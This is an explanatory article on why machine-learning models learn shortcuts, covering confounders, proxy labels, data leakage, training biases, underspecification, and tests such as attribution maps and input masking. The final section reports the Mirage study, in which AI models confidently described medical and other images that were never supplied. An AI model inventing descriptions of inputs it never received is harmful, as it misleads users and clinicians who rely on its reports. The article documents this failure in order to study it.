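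Ranking fields one at a time takes little compute, but it can miss fields that reveal the label only in combination. If the label depends on whether two fields match, each field alone may score 0 even though the pair reveals the label. Wang and colleagues reason that any field a model exploits must share information with the label and so should rank high, but this doesn't hold for such pairs. A baseline model trained on all the metadata together can find them.

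Some confounders do not appear in any metadata. Protserov and colleagues studied software that marks where a surgeon can safely cut during gallbladder removal. Experienced surgeons keep their instruments in the safe zone and point the light at it. Of the 2,627 images in the dataset, 2,473 contained an instrument. A model could learn to mark the area around the instrument as safe, which would be dangerous if a novice held it outside the safe zone. To check for this, a developer could mark the instrument's tip in a few hundred images and measure how well its position alone predicts the safe zone.

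A baseline that scores nearly as well as the real model does not prove that the real model uses the same clues. Showing that requires testing the trained model, for example by masking parts of its input. A low baseline score rules out only the variables included in the baseline. A list of scanners and dates would not have included the inverted colours at Mount Sinai unless someone had already noticed them.

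### Proxy labels

A proxy label records something easier to measure than the outcome the user cares about, such as arrests instead of crimes or clicks instead of interest. A model can predict the proxy accurately and still be wrong about the outcome.

The best-known case is a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software ranked patients by their predicted health care costs for the coming year, assuming that sicker patients cost more. It did not use race as an input. The study covered about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one hospital. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the software predicted its label well. But at the score that automatically qualified a patient for the program, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

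This happened because care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because of unequal access to treatment. The researchers estimated that ranking patients by illness would have raised Black patients' share of the automatic places from about 18% to 47%.

To catch this kind of error, a developer has to compare the proxy with a more direct measure of the outcome within each group. Overall agreement between the two is not enough. In an invented example, each chronic condition adds $2,000 to a patient's yearly cost in group A and $1,500 in group B. Cost then tracks illness perfectly within both groups, but a patient who costs $6,000 has three conditions in group A and four in group B. The error appears only when the developer compares the number of conditions between the groups among patients with similar costs.

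A sample is usually enough for this. If the number of conditions per patient has a standard deviation of 2.5, about 100 patients per group at a given cost would be enough to detect a difference of one condition 80% of the time. But the more direct measure may share some of the proxy's bias, because people who seldom see a doctor have both lower bills and fewer recorded diagnoses. The true gap in Obermeyer's data may therefore have been larger than 26%.

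A label can also mean different things in different parts of a dataset. In the pneumonia study, software derived the labels from radiologists' written reports, and it applied a looser standard at Mount Sinai, where a report that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility counted as positive. Mount Sinai's patients were also sicker. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which were used for people too unstable to go to the radiology department. Zech and colleagues could not say how much of the gap between the pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2% came from the patients and how much from the labels. To find out, the same radiologists could relabel a few hundred X-rays from each hospital without knowing where they came from.

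Replacing the label can remove much of the error. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the software's manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients with the same score fell by 84%.

### Leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that reported leakage in 294 papers in total. They regard this as a minimum, since most of the reviewers read the papers without checking the code. The 22 reviews were not a representative sample, so the total can't be used to estimate an error rate. They also define leakage more broadly than usual, so that it covers the differences between hospitals in the pneumonia study.

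Kapoor and Narayanan then examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Of 124 papers, 12 predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, the same four that claimed complex models were better. After they corrected the errors, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth.

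Three of the four errors involved imputation, filling in missing values with estimates from the rest of the data. If a program fills the gaps in the training and test data together, the estimates can carry information from one to the other. In the fourth paper, some of the inputs were proxies for the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan give a medical example of that error, a model that predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included drugs used to treat it. Zech and colleagues mention a similar risk with X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show the tube doctors insert to treat them. A model that detects the tube might score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis.

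Another common error is choosing variables before dividing the data into training and test sets. In the earlier example of 10,000 unrelated variables and 100 weeks of hospital admissions, the average of the ten variables with the strongest chance correlations had a correlation of about 0.76 with admissions. If the developer picks those ten using all 100 weeks and then sets half the weeks aside for testing, the average will do about as well on the test weeks, because the developer also used those weeks to choose the variables. If the developer picks the variables using only the training weeks, the expected correlation on the test weeks is 0.

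#### Duplicates and related records

Leakage also occurs when the same patient, or nearly the same record, appears in both the training and the test data. Suppose a developer has ten scans from each patient and randomly assigns 80% of the scans to training. For any test scan, the chance that none of the patient's other nine scans is in the training data is 0.2^9, or about one in two million. Even with two scans per patient, about 80% of the test scans will come from a patient whose other scan is in the training data. A model that has memorised patients can then score well on the test without having learned to recognise the disease.

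Khang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence-driven computational biology*, extend the warning to near-duplicates that do not come from the same patient. Proteins from one family can be so similar that training a model on some and testing it on others reveals little about how well it handles unfamiliar proteins. They cite DeepFam, a program that predicts what proteins do, which performed well on close relatives of its training examples but poorly on distant ones. A developer can check for this problem by measuring how far each test record is from the most similar training record, then comparing the model's scores on the near and far records.

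Combining public datasets can introduce unnoticed duplicates. Protserov and colleagues found that several collections of gallbladder surgery images overlapped with one another and with their own data, and removed the overlaps before training.

#### A signal that the processing created

Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues reported in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020) that most types of cancer have a distinctive set of microbes. They had searched for microbial DNA in more than 17,000 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American collection of genetic data. Most of their models identified the type of cancer with 95% to 100% accuracy.

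In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) re-analysed the data from a cancer microbiome study and found two faults, one of them in the bacterial counts. Many of the bacterial genomes in the reference database contained stretches of human DNA, and the database had no human genome, so the software counted human DNA from the tumours as bacterial. For *Streptococcus*, the original study had an average of 560,000 fragments per bladder sample, while the re-analysis found 36.

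The other fault was in the normalisation, a step meant to remove differences between laboratories. None of the 79 samples of one adrenal cancer contained any DNA from a certain shrimp virus. After normalisation, 71 of them had the same value for that virus, and fewer than 80 of the other 17,500 or so samples had a value that low. The virus became the most important feature for identifying adrenal cancer. To measure the effect, Gihawi and colleagues ran the original classification code on the normalised values for samples and microbes whose raw counts were all 0. Across 32 types of cancer, the models correctly identified a median of 94% of the samples of the type in question and correctly rejected a median of 90% of the others.

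Gihawi and colleagues do not know exactly where the normalisation went wrong. They suggest that the cancer type may have leaked into the normalised data because the method was supervised, meaning it used information about the samples to decide which differences to keep. Poore and colleagues replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, defending the main conclusion with new analyses. *Nature* retracted the original paper in June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. Other papers had cited it 610 times by then, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024). Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* that Knight accepted the retraction but maintained that the major conclusions were true.

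More than a dozen other studies had used the same data. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one of them, on cancer survival and drug response, because they could not reproduce their results with an updated method.

Later work has found a smaller and less certain signal. Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, compared two cleaned versions of the data, one from the original team and one from its critics. For about 20 of 24 cancer types, the two versions of the data for that cancer resembled each other more than they resembled data for other cancers. Both versions detected human papillomavirus reliably, but neither was reliable for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. For most cancers, the data had no more links between microbes and cell types in the tumour than shuffled data did. Ma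 and colleagues conclude that the cancer-specific patterns are biological. Their comparison makes an error in one team's processing a less likely explanation, but both versions come from the same samples, so a contaminant that entered at one hospital or laboratory could appear in both.

#### How to split the data

Developers can prevent most leakage by dividing the data by patient, site and time before processing it. All records from one patient, frames from one video or proteins from one family go on the same side of the split. If the model is meant for new hospitals, some hospitals belong entirely in the test data. If it is meant to forecast, the test data have to come from after the training period, with a gap in between when the series is autocorrelated. For a weekly series with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9 that falls by 10% with each additional week, values 20 weeks apart have a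 correlation of about 0.12, so a 20-week gap removes most of the correlation between the training and test data.

Splitting data by both hospital and time leaves some records out of both the training and test sets. Suppose three hospitals each contribute the same number of records, spread evenly over ten years. Training on the first eight years from two hospitals uses 53% of the records, and testing on the last two years from the third uses 7%. The remaining 40% can be used to test the effects of time and place separately. Records from the training hospitals' last two years show how the model performs in a later period, and records from the third hospital's first eight years show how it performs in a new place.

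The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on the claim being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan accept related records in both sets if the same relation will exist when the model is used, as when a clinic forecasts next month's readings for existing patients.

After the split, every step that learns from the data, including imputation, normalisation and variable selection, should be fitted on the training data alone and then applied unchanged to the test data. A good split does not remove confounding. Zech and colleagues kept each patient in only one of the two sets, and Protserov and colleagues did the same with each video, but the hospital in the first study and the surgeon's instruments in the second were equally predictive in both sets.

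### In what order to run the checks

A developer should first write down whom the model is for, when it will make its predictions and what information will exist then. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a treatment record is a fair input or a leak. Kapoor and Narayanan provide a 21-question form for recording them. The next step is to check the labels, because later checks cannot fix a model that predicts the wrong thing. The developer then removes duplicates and splits the data before training the metadata baseline, since looking for strong clues in the full dataset would itself be a leak.

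The last check is to run the whole pipeline on labels shuffled before the first processing step. If the cancer type did leak into the microbe data during normalisation, this check would have exposed the leak, because the models would have predicted the shuffled types too. Shuffling after normalisation would have hidden it. The developer should also shuffle labels between patients and keep each patient's records together, so that a high score reveals a model that has memorised patients. Shuffling cannot detect confounders or inputs from after the diagnosis, because it also breaks their link with the label.

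How to interpret a failed check depends on the fault. If the metadata baseline does nearly as well as the model, the model's score is not evidence that it has learned the core feature, although it may have. A model trained on a bad proxy label can still be useful for predicting the proxy. For example, a hospital might want to predict costs when it plans a budget. Leakage invalidates the score, so researchers have to correct the error and rerun the analysis rather than subtract a few points for caution. The result may still hold. In the civil-war papers, the complex models could still predict wars after the corrections, but no better than logistic regression.

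## Why training settles on the misleading feature

A model can learn a shortcut even with clean labels and a careful split, because the usual training method, empirical risk minimization, does not distinguish shortcuts from core features. It chooses the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which starts from random weights, the numbers that set how much each part of the input counts, and changes them in small steps to reduce a loss. The loss is used in place of a simple count of errors, and it also penalises right answers given with little confidence.

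### When the misleading feature is more accurate

In the cow and camel example, the background matches the label in 95% of the training photographs and the shape in 90%. It might seem that a model using both would beat a model using either. Assume that the two cues err independently for each animal. A grassy background is then 19 times as likely with a cow as with a camel (0.95 / 0.05), and a cow-like shape is 9 times as likely (0.90 / 0.10). The best way to combine independent cues is to multiply these ratios or, equivalently, to add their logarithms, which are called log-odds weights:

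Background: ln 19 ≈ 2.94

Shape: ln 9 ≈ 2.20

When the cues conflict, the background outweighs the shape by about 0.75, so the odds are roughly 2 to 1 that the background is right. In 1,000 photographs, the cues conflict in 140, and the background is right in 95 of those and the shape in 45. The best rule therefore follows the background in every conflict and gives the same answers as a rule that ignores shape. Adding the shape changes only the model's confidence, which is 99.4% when the cues agree and 68% when they conflict.

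Unlimited data from the same source would not stop a model from learning shortcuts of this kind, because they lower the error that training minimizes. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a form of linear regression, that relying on a spurious feature can reduce the error on new data from the same source.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, in which case the most accurate model for those photographs would have had to use the ink. The ink would be no help with a patient whom no doctor had examined yet.

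A second core cue can change the outcome. If the animal's gait were also visible and matched the label 90% of the time, with independent errors, the two core cues together would have a weight of 4.39, enough to outweigh the background. The best rule would then score 98% on the training photographs and 90% in the region where the background is uninformative, a loss of 8 points instead of 45.

### When the core feature would be enough

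In many tasks, the core feature is sufficient by itself. If every photograph showed the animal's shape well enough to identify it, a model could score 100% without the background, and the log-odds argument would give no reason to use it. Models often use the background anyway. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied why in tasks that were as easy as possible.

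Nagarajan and colleagues' simplest task has two cues, shape and background, each +1 when it points to one label and −1 when it points to the other. A linear model multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results and predicts the label from the sign of the total. The team first considered the max-margin model, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a total with the correct sign and a size of at least 1. Gradient descent approaches this model if it runs long enough on data that a linear model can separate. If shape always matches the label, the max-margin model has a weight of 1 on shape and 0 on background, even if 95% of the cows are on grass, so the simplest version of the cow problem does not reproduce the failure.

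An animal's shape shows more clearly in some photographs than in others. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shape cue is 1 in a clear photograph of a cow and 0.2 in a faint one, with the signs reversed for camels, and that the background cue is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. Shape still identifies every animal, but a model that uses only shape needs a weight of 5 to bring the faint cows up to a total of 1. Faint photographs are rare, so the large group of animals on their usual background contains some, while the small group of exceptions may contain none. In that case, smaller weights of 1.67 on shape and 0.67 on background are enough. A faint cow on grass gets 0.2 × 1.67 + 0.67 = 1, and a clear cow on sand gets 1.67 − 0.67 = 1. But a faint cow on sand, which was missing from the training data, gets 0.2 × 1.67 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the model labels it a camel.

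Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions with the core feature alone, divided by the size needed to fit all the data that way. They proved that, for a background cue of ±1, the max-margin model's background weight is between

1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1

If the exceptions are few and easy to fit, r is small and the background weight is large. At r = 0.01, the background weight is at least 0.8. It falls to 0 when the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole dataset, which makes r equal to 1. In tests on handwritten digits, the weights needed to fit the data grew with the number of examples. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that larger samples contain more hard cases, but did not prove it.

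Training can also fail without any geometric skew, because gradient descent runs for a limited time. At the start, all the weights are near 0 and every photograph has about the same influence. If 95 photographs in 100 have the usual background, 95 push the background weight up and 5 push it down, for a net push of 90. All 100 push the shape weight up. After the first step, the background weight is 90% of the shape weight, even though only shape is a perfect cue.

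Later steps correct this very slowly, because the loss shrinks as the model becomes more confident, and the steps shrink with it. With the exponential loss that Nagarajan and colleagues analysed, the background weight in this example levels off at about 1.47, half of ln 19, while the shape weight grows with the logarithm of the training time. At a step size of 1, the shape weight would reach ten times the background weight after roughly 6 million steps and twenty times after about 14 trillion. The remaining background weight does no harm in a clear photograph, but it can change the model's answer when the shape is faint or the background unusually vivid.

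This second problem is a statistical skew, since it depends on how many examples there are of each kind. To isolate it, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every training image, one with a misleading cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the contradicting ones 10 to 1. Duplicates add no new cases to fit, so the geometry stayed the same. Neural networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the cue, for both handwritten digits and small photographs of objects.

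Developers can offset a statistical skew by copying the exceptions or giving them extra weight in training, but this adds no hard cases. Removing a geometric skew takes new and varied exceptions, such as faint cows on sand. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that linear models in their easy tasks don't rely on the misleading cue once both skews are gone. They expect other causes of failure in harder tasks and deeper networks.

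### Simplicity bias

One cause is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules before complicated ones. This often helps, because simple rules are less likely to fit noise. But a rule that separates white swans from bears by colour is simpler than one that uses shape, and it fails on polar bears. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and defines a feature as simpler if the boundary needed to separate the labels with it has fewer straight pieces.

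Shah and colleagues built images with a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough, or nearly enough, to identify the label. A network trained on the vehicles alone scored 95.4%. Four standard networks trained on the combined images used only the digits. Shuffling the vehicles between images did not change their answers, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

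The bias persisted even when it reduced accuracy. In artificial data, Shah and colleagues combined a simple feature that could predict the label 95% of the time with several complex features that could each predict it perfectly. Networks trained on the complex features alone scored 100%. When the simple feature was present, networks ignored the complex ones and scored 94% to 95% on new data. Training missed a better model here, unlike in the log-odds example, where the model relied on the background because it was the more accurate cue.

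The experiments used artificial data, and Shah and colleagues hypothesize that the spurious features in real data also tend to be the simple ones. This is plausible for complex systems, because a coincidental trend is a straight line, whereas the real cause of a recession or an epidemic may act only above a threshold or in combination with something else. But simplicity cannot explain every shortcut, because the core feature was also simple in the tasks that Nagarajan and colleagues studied.

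In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later defined simplicity bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can do harm even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no obvious shortcut, because one group may be more complex for the model than another.

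### Memorising the exceptions

A network with enough weights can fit every training example by memorising those that contradict the rule it has learned. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied how this affects worst-group error, the error rate in the group of examples where a model does worst. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. To counteract the imbalance, they reweighted the examples so that each combination of hair colour and gender had equal influence on training.

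The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on new photographs. The largest networks made no errors on the training photographs and had a lower average error on new ones than the smallest network, but their worst-group error on new ones was over 60%. On photographs of birds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model large enough to fit all the training data did better than 42.4%.

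In the cow example, a model that relies on the background has to memorise 50 exceptions to fit all 1,000 training photographs, while one that relies on shape has to memorise the 100 photographs in which the software misreads the shape. Memorising more photographs takes larger weights, and training tends towards solutions with small weights, so it favours the background. Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model. A small model cannot memorise either set, so under reweighting it has to learn a rule that also works for the exceptions.

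Without reweighting, the worst-group error was high at every model size, so small models are not safe either, and the larger networks lost only the benefit of reweighting. In simulations, larger models did better on the worst group when the groups were balanced or the misleading feature carried no information. But a large network memorises the 50 training exceptions, which hides the errors the background rule would otherwise make on them. The network then fails only on new exceptions, so the developer has to keep some exceptions out of training to detect the problem.

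### Where in the network the shortcut forms

A shortcut confined to one layer of a deep network would be easy to remove. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether shortcuts are localized in this way, using four types of image network, each divided into six blocks of layers. They trained one copy of each network on clean data and another on data with a shortcut, such as a faint digit in the corner that nearly always matched the label. They also trained hybrids in which some blocks learned from clean data and the rest from the shortcut data. They then compared the hybrids' errors to measure how much each block contributed.

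No single block accounted for the shortcut. In networks pretrained on a large photograph collection, the earlier blocks picked up the misleading feature and the later ones stopped using the core feature. Training only the last block on clean data removed 67% to 88% of the extra error in the experiments with the strongest correlations, so the earlier blocks still carried much of the information about the core feature. That result fits the hair-colour and bird tasks as well as the digit task. It may not hold for networks trained from scratch, because they have no pretraining to preserve the core feature.

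Which layers picked up the misleading feature also depended on the feature. Tsoy and Konstantinov describe the shallow layers as mainly responsible, but in the hair-colour task, about 60% of this learning happened in the fifth of the six blocks. A repair aimed at particular layers therefore has to be worked out again for each dataset and type of network.

### Underspecification

Two models trained in the same way often fail in different ways, contrary to what the explanations so far suggest. Underspecification means that many models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently under new conditions. The model a developer gets can depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

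D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet, identical except for the random seed. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. In a stress test using heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points, so two copies that scored the same on the ordinary test could easily differ by 5 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

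The same thing happened with a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies performed similarly on photographs from the cameras used in training, but their performance varied more on photographs from a new type of camera. That test had only 287 photographs, but D'Amour and colleagues calculated that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

Complex systems are especially prone to underspecification because their variables move together and their records are short. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each patient infects per day and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. Case counts from those weeks can be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.2 per day both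 when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.6 and D = 2.5. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair and about 6% with the second. A study of how long patients stay infectious would help identify the right pair, whereas more case counts from the same weeks would not.

Comparing copies of a model trained with different random seeds can help a developer diagnose a failure. If ten copies all fail a stress test to the same degree, the training data probably reward the shortcut, and another run will not help. If some copies pass, the data don't determine which feature the model learns, and the developer needs extra information to choose one. Agreement between copies doesn't prove that they are safe, because changing the seed explores only a few of the models that fit the data.

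### Whether larger models and broader pretraining help

Pretraining, which means training a model on a large general collection before adapting it to a task, can greatly improve performance under changed conditions. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. It scored 55.5% on the pixelated images, compared with 19.7% for the smaller network, but the scores of its copies still varied much more on the stress tests than on the ordinary test.

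In the largest recent comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models that match images with text, without training them further for the task. One test used the celebrity photographs, with gender as the only misleading cue. Another used cars pasted onto city or country scenes beside an object such as a traffic light or a cow, so both the scene and the object were misleading cues. The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 if the larger model always does better and 0 if size makes no consistent difference.

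| | Ordinary accuracy (ImageNet) | Worst group, one misleading cue | Worst group, two misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights in the model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models also tend to be newer and to have better data, so Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size. The larger model had higher ordinary accuracy in 25 of 26 comparisons. With one misleading cue, its worst-group accuracy was lower in 16 of the 26, and the average change across all 26 was a loss of 0.6 points. With two misleading cues, the average loss was 4.2 points, but individual changes ranged from a loss of 48 points to a gain of 35. These results are weak evidence that size does harm, but they show that a developer cannot count on a larger model to improve worst-group accuracy.

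Sarridis and colleagues have more confidence in carefully selected data, citing a 25-point advantage for a curated dataset over an unfiltered one of similar size. They attribute this advantage to curation alone, but that claim is too strong because each dataset's average comes from a different mix of models. Their other results are less consistent. With one misleading cue, models trained on a filtered dataset of about a billion images averaged 81% on the worst group, compared with 53% for models trained on unfiltered images from the same pool. With two cues, both groups of models averaged 62%.

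Other studies also found that size and pretraining help but don't solve the problem. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tested models that score AI systems' answers to questions about images. The model with 8 billion weights was more accurate overall than those with 2 and 4 billion, but all three did poorly on the hardest change of data. In a test of misleading backgrounds in *Corner Cases* (2025), a network pretrained on ImageNet scored 65% on the easy images and 17% on the hard ones. The test also varied the objects' size and position, so the background may not explain the whole drop.

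Letting a language model reason for longer does not reliably help either. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models on predicting students' grades from records that included hours of study, which mattered, and sleep and stress, which hardly did. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 and some other models of the time became less accurate, and their predictions relied less on study hours and more on the less relevant features. Qwen3-32B, however, became more accurate. None of these studies covers the largest models of late 2026, and the biggest model that Sarridis and colleagues tested had 3.6 billion weights.

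The cow example suggests why broader data should help more dependably than a larger model. Suppose the developer replaces some of the training photographs with ones from the region where the background matches the label only half the time. Once these make up more than a ninth of the total, the background matches the label in under 90% of the photographs, and shape becomes the more accurate cue. The two skews could still leave the model relying somewhat on the background, but it would no longer need to do so to minimize its average error. A larger network trained on the original 1,000 photographs would still have only 50 exceptions to learn from.

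## Finding out what a trained model relies on

A metadata baseline shows which shortcuts the data make possible, but only tests on the trained model can show whether it uses one. The four main kinds of test, from weakest to strongest, are mapping the parts of the input that influenced an answer, removing the part that ought to matter, scoring the model within groups that share a suspected confounder, and changing one feature while leaving the rest alone. The stronger tests take more preparation, and the last two work only for features that a person or program has already proposed.

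### Attribution maps

An attribution method estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. For images, the result is usually a heatmap over the picture. Grad-CAM, a common method, measures how strongly the score for a label responds to small changes in a late layer of the network, and traces the response back to areas of the picture. Another method, SHAP, hides parts of the picture in many combinations and records how the output changes. A part's contribution is the average change from revealing it, across all the orders in which the parts could be revealed.

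In the cow example, suppose a model combines background and shape with the best log-odds weights. For a cow on grass, its confidence in "cow" is 50% with both cues hidden, 95% with only the background visible, 90% with only the shape and 99.4% with both. Revealing the background adds 45 percentage points if it comes first and 9.4 if it comes second, an average of 27. The same calculation gives 22 for the shape. This model follows the background whenever the two cues conflict, but because the averages are close, a heatmap would show the animal and the grass in similar colours, and a developer might conclude that the model relies mainly on the animal. Maps of exceptions are more informative than maps of typical cases. For a cow on sand, the background contributes −51 points and the shape only +34.

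Maps can help distinguish models that score alike. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes a study that Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published in *Communications Materials* in October 2026. They trained two networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction patterns, the images that form when a crystal scatters X-rays. Both networks had first learned from ImageNet photographs, and one had also learned from simulated diffraction patterns, before the researchers trained them on only 250 experimental patterns.

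Two networks, one trained with simulated X-ray diffraction patterns and one without, were similarly accurate in conventional tests. Attention maps and robustness tests showed that the network trained without simulated patterns used background texture and pixel noise, while the other used the Bragg reflections, the parts of the pattern that depend on the crystal's structure. Yue, Mehdi and colleagues had earlier simulated patterns for the same alloy in *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*. A simulator calculates each pattern from the crystal, so training on its output probably steered the network towards the reflections. A network trained on only 250 experimental patterns can fit them in many other ways.

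The robustness tests matter because a strange-looking map is weak evidence by itself. *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) used Grad-CAM on a network that distinguishes two nickel compounds by their diffraction patterns. For one compound, the network relied on regions that looked empty instead of the bright spots. The researchers overlaid the two compounds' patterns and found a possible physical reason. An empty region could plausibly help identify a compound if the other compound would have produced a spot there.

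The opposite error, in which a map highlights the right region but the model uses the wrong feature in it, can also occur and is harder to notice. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. Doctors examine the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and compare the hollow at its centre with the whole disc. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. SHAP highlighted the disc and the edges of the photograph, which differed among the three cameras that supplied the data.

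Sourget and colleagues then tested directly whether a network relies on disc size. A network trained on cut-out discs had an AUC of 0.78. When they enlarged the cut-outs in the glaucoma photographs only, the AUC rose to 1.0, even at the smallest enlargement they tried. This suggests that the network responds to size, though an enlarged cut-out also shows a ring of retina around the disc, which could have been the cue. Disc size varies between populations, so a model that depends on it could do worse for groups with few photographs in the training data.

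In the same study, SHAP maps of chest X-rays exposed one easily recognised shortcut by highlighting the pacemaker as well as the heart in patients with enlarged hearts. Other maps highlighted the edges of the X-ray for no apparent reason, so the researchers could not identify a shortcut to remove. SHAP also explains one image at a time, so it may miss a clue present in every image, such as noise from a particular scanner.

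For tabular data, attribution methods give each variable a score for how much the model relies on it. The scores describe one model and are not evidence of what causes the outcome. When variables are correlated, as they are in an economy, the scores might change if the developer retrained the model with another random seed.

### Removing the input that should matter

If a model still does well after the developer removes the core feature from its inputs, it must be using something else. The developer can train a new model on the reduced inputs to find out whether they contain other usable clues, or give the reduced inputs to the existing model to find out whether it uses those clues.

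Using 93,203 chest X-rays from a public collection, Sourget and colleagues trained a network on images with the lungs covered by a black box and tested it on X-rays masked the same way. Its AUC was at least 0.74 for each of five conditions, including pneumonia. A model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.60 for pneumonia, so the borders of the images contained more information about pneumonia than those basic facts did. Networks trained on whole X-rays did better on X-rays with the lungs cut out than on the lungs alone for all five conditions.

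The masks may explain part of that result. Keeping only what lies inside the outline of the lungs removes the heart and much of the space where fluid collects, both of which matter for some of the conditions. When Sourget and colleagues kept everything inside a box around the lungs, the scores rose considerably. A black mask also makes a picture unlike anything in the training data, so a network may fail on it even if it normally uses the lungs. Cutting out the lungs can also leave information behind, because the hole shows their shape. Cutting out a box instead avoids this but removes more of the picture.

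To check whether the masked X-rays still allowed a legitimate diagnosis, the researchers asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read some. The resident found 2 of the 35 cases of disease in images without the lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart that was still visible. So the networks were using clues that this doctor did not, which makes a shortcut likely but doesn't prove one. Networks trained with the box over the lungs scored between 0.52 and 0.58 on another hospital's X-rays, which also suggests a shortcut. But they had never been given whole images before, which may have lowered their scores.

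The glaucoma networks passed the removal test. They scored 0.58 with the optic disc removed and 0.44 with a box covering it, where chance is 0.5. The test could not detect a reliance on disc size, because removing the disc also removes its size.

#### Questions about missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked AI models questions about pictures in 20 fields, from medicine to satellite photographs, without attaching the pictures. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When the questions included the kind of instructions evaluators often add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The preprint had not yet gone through peer review when Live Science covered it in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*.

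The researchers also ran four models on six standard tests of visual understanding and divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. This ratio averaged 70% to 80%. It ranged from 60% to 99% on individual tests, with the medical tests at the upper end.

The ratio of a model's score without images to its score with them overstates how much the model relies on text, because both scores include lucky guesses. Suppose a test has four options per question, and a model scores 60% with images and 45% without. The ratio is 75%, but guessing alone would score 25%. Subtracting that from both scores leaves 35 points with images and 20 without, so the text accounts for 57% of what the model achieved beyond guessing, which is still a lot for a test of vision.

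Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on the public questions from the largest chest X-ray question set, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models that were given the images, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Many answers must have been predictable from the wording, so a high score on that test is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays. But a model that can answer from the text may still use the image when it has one, and the images did improve the four models' accuracy on average.

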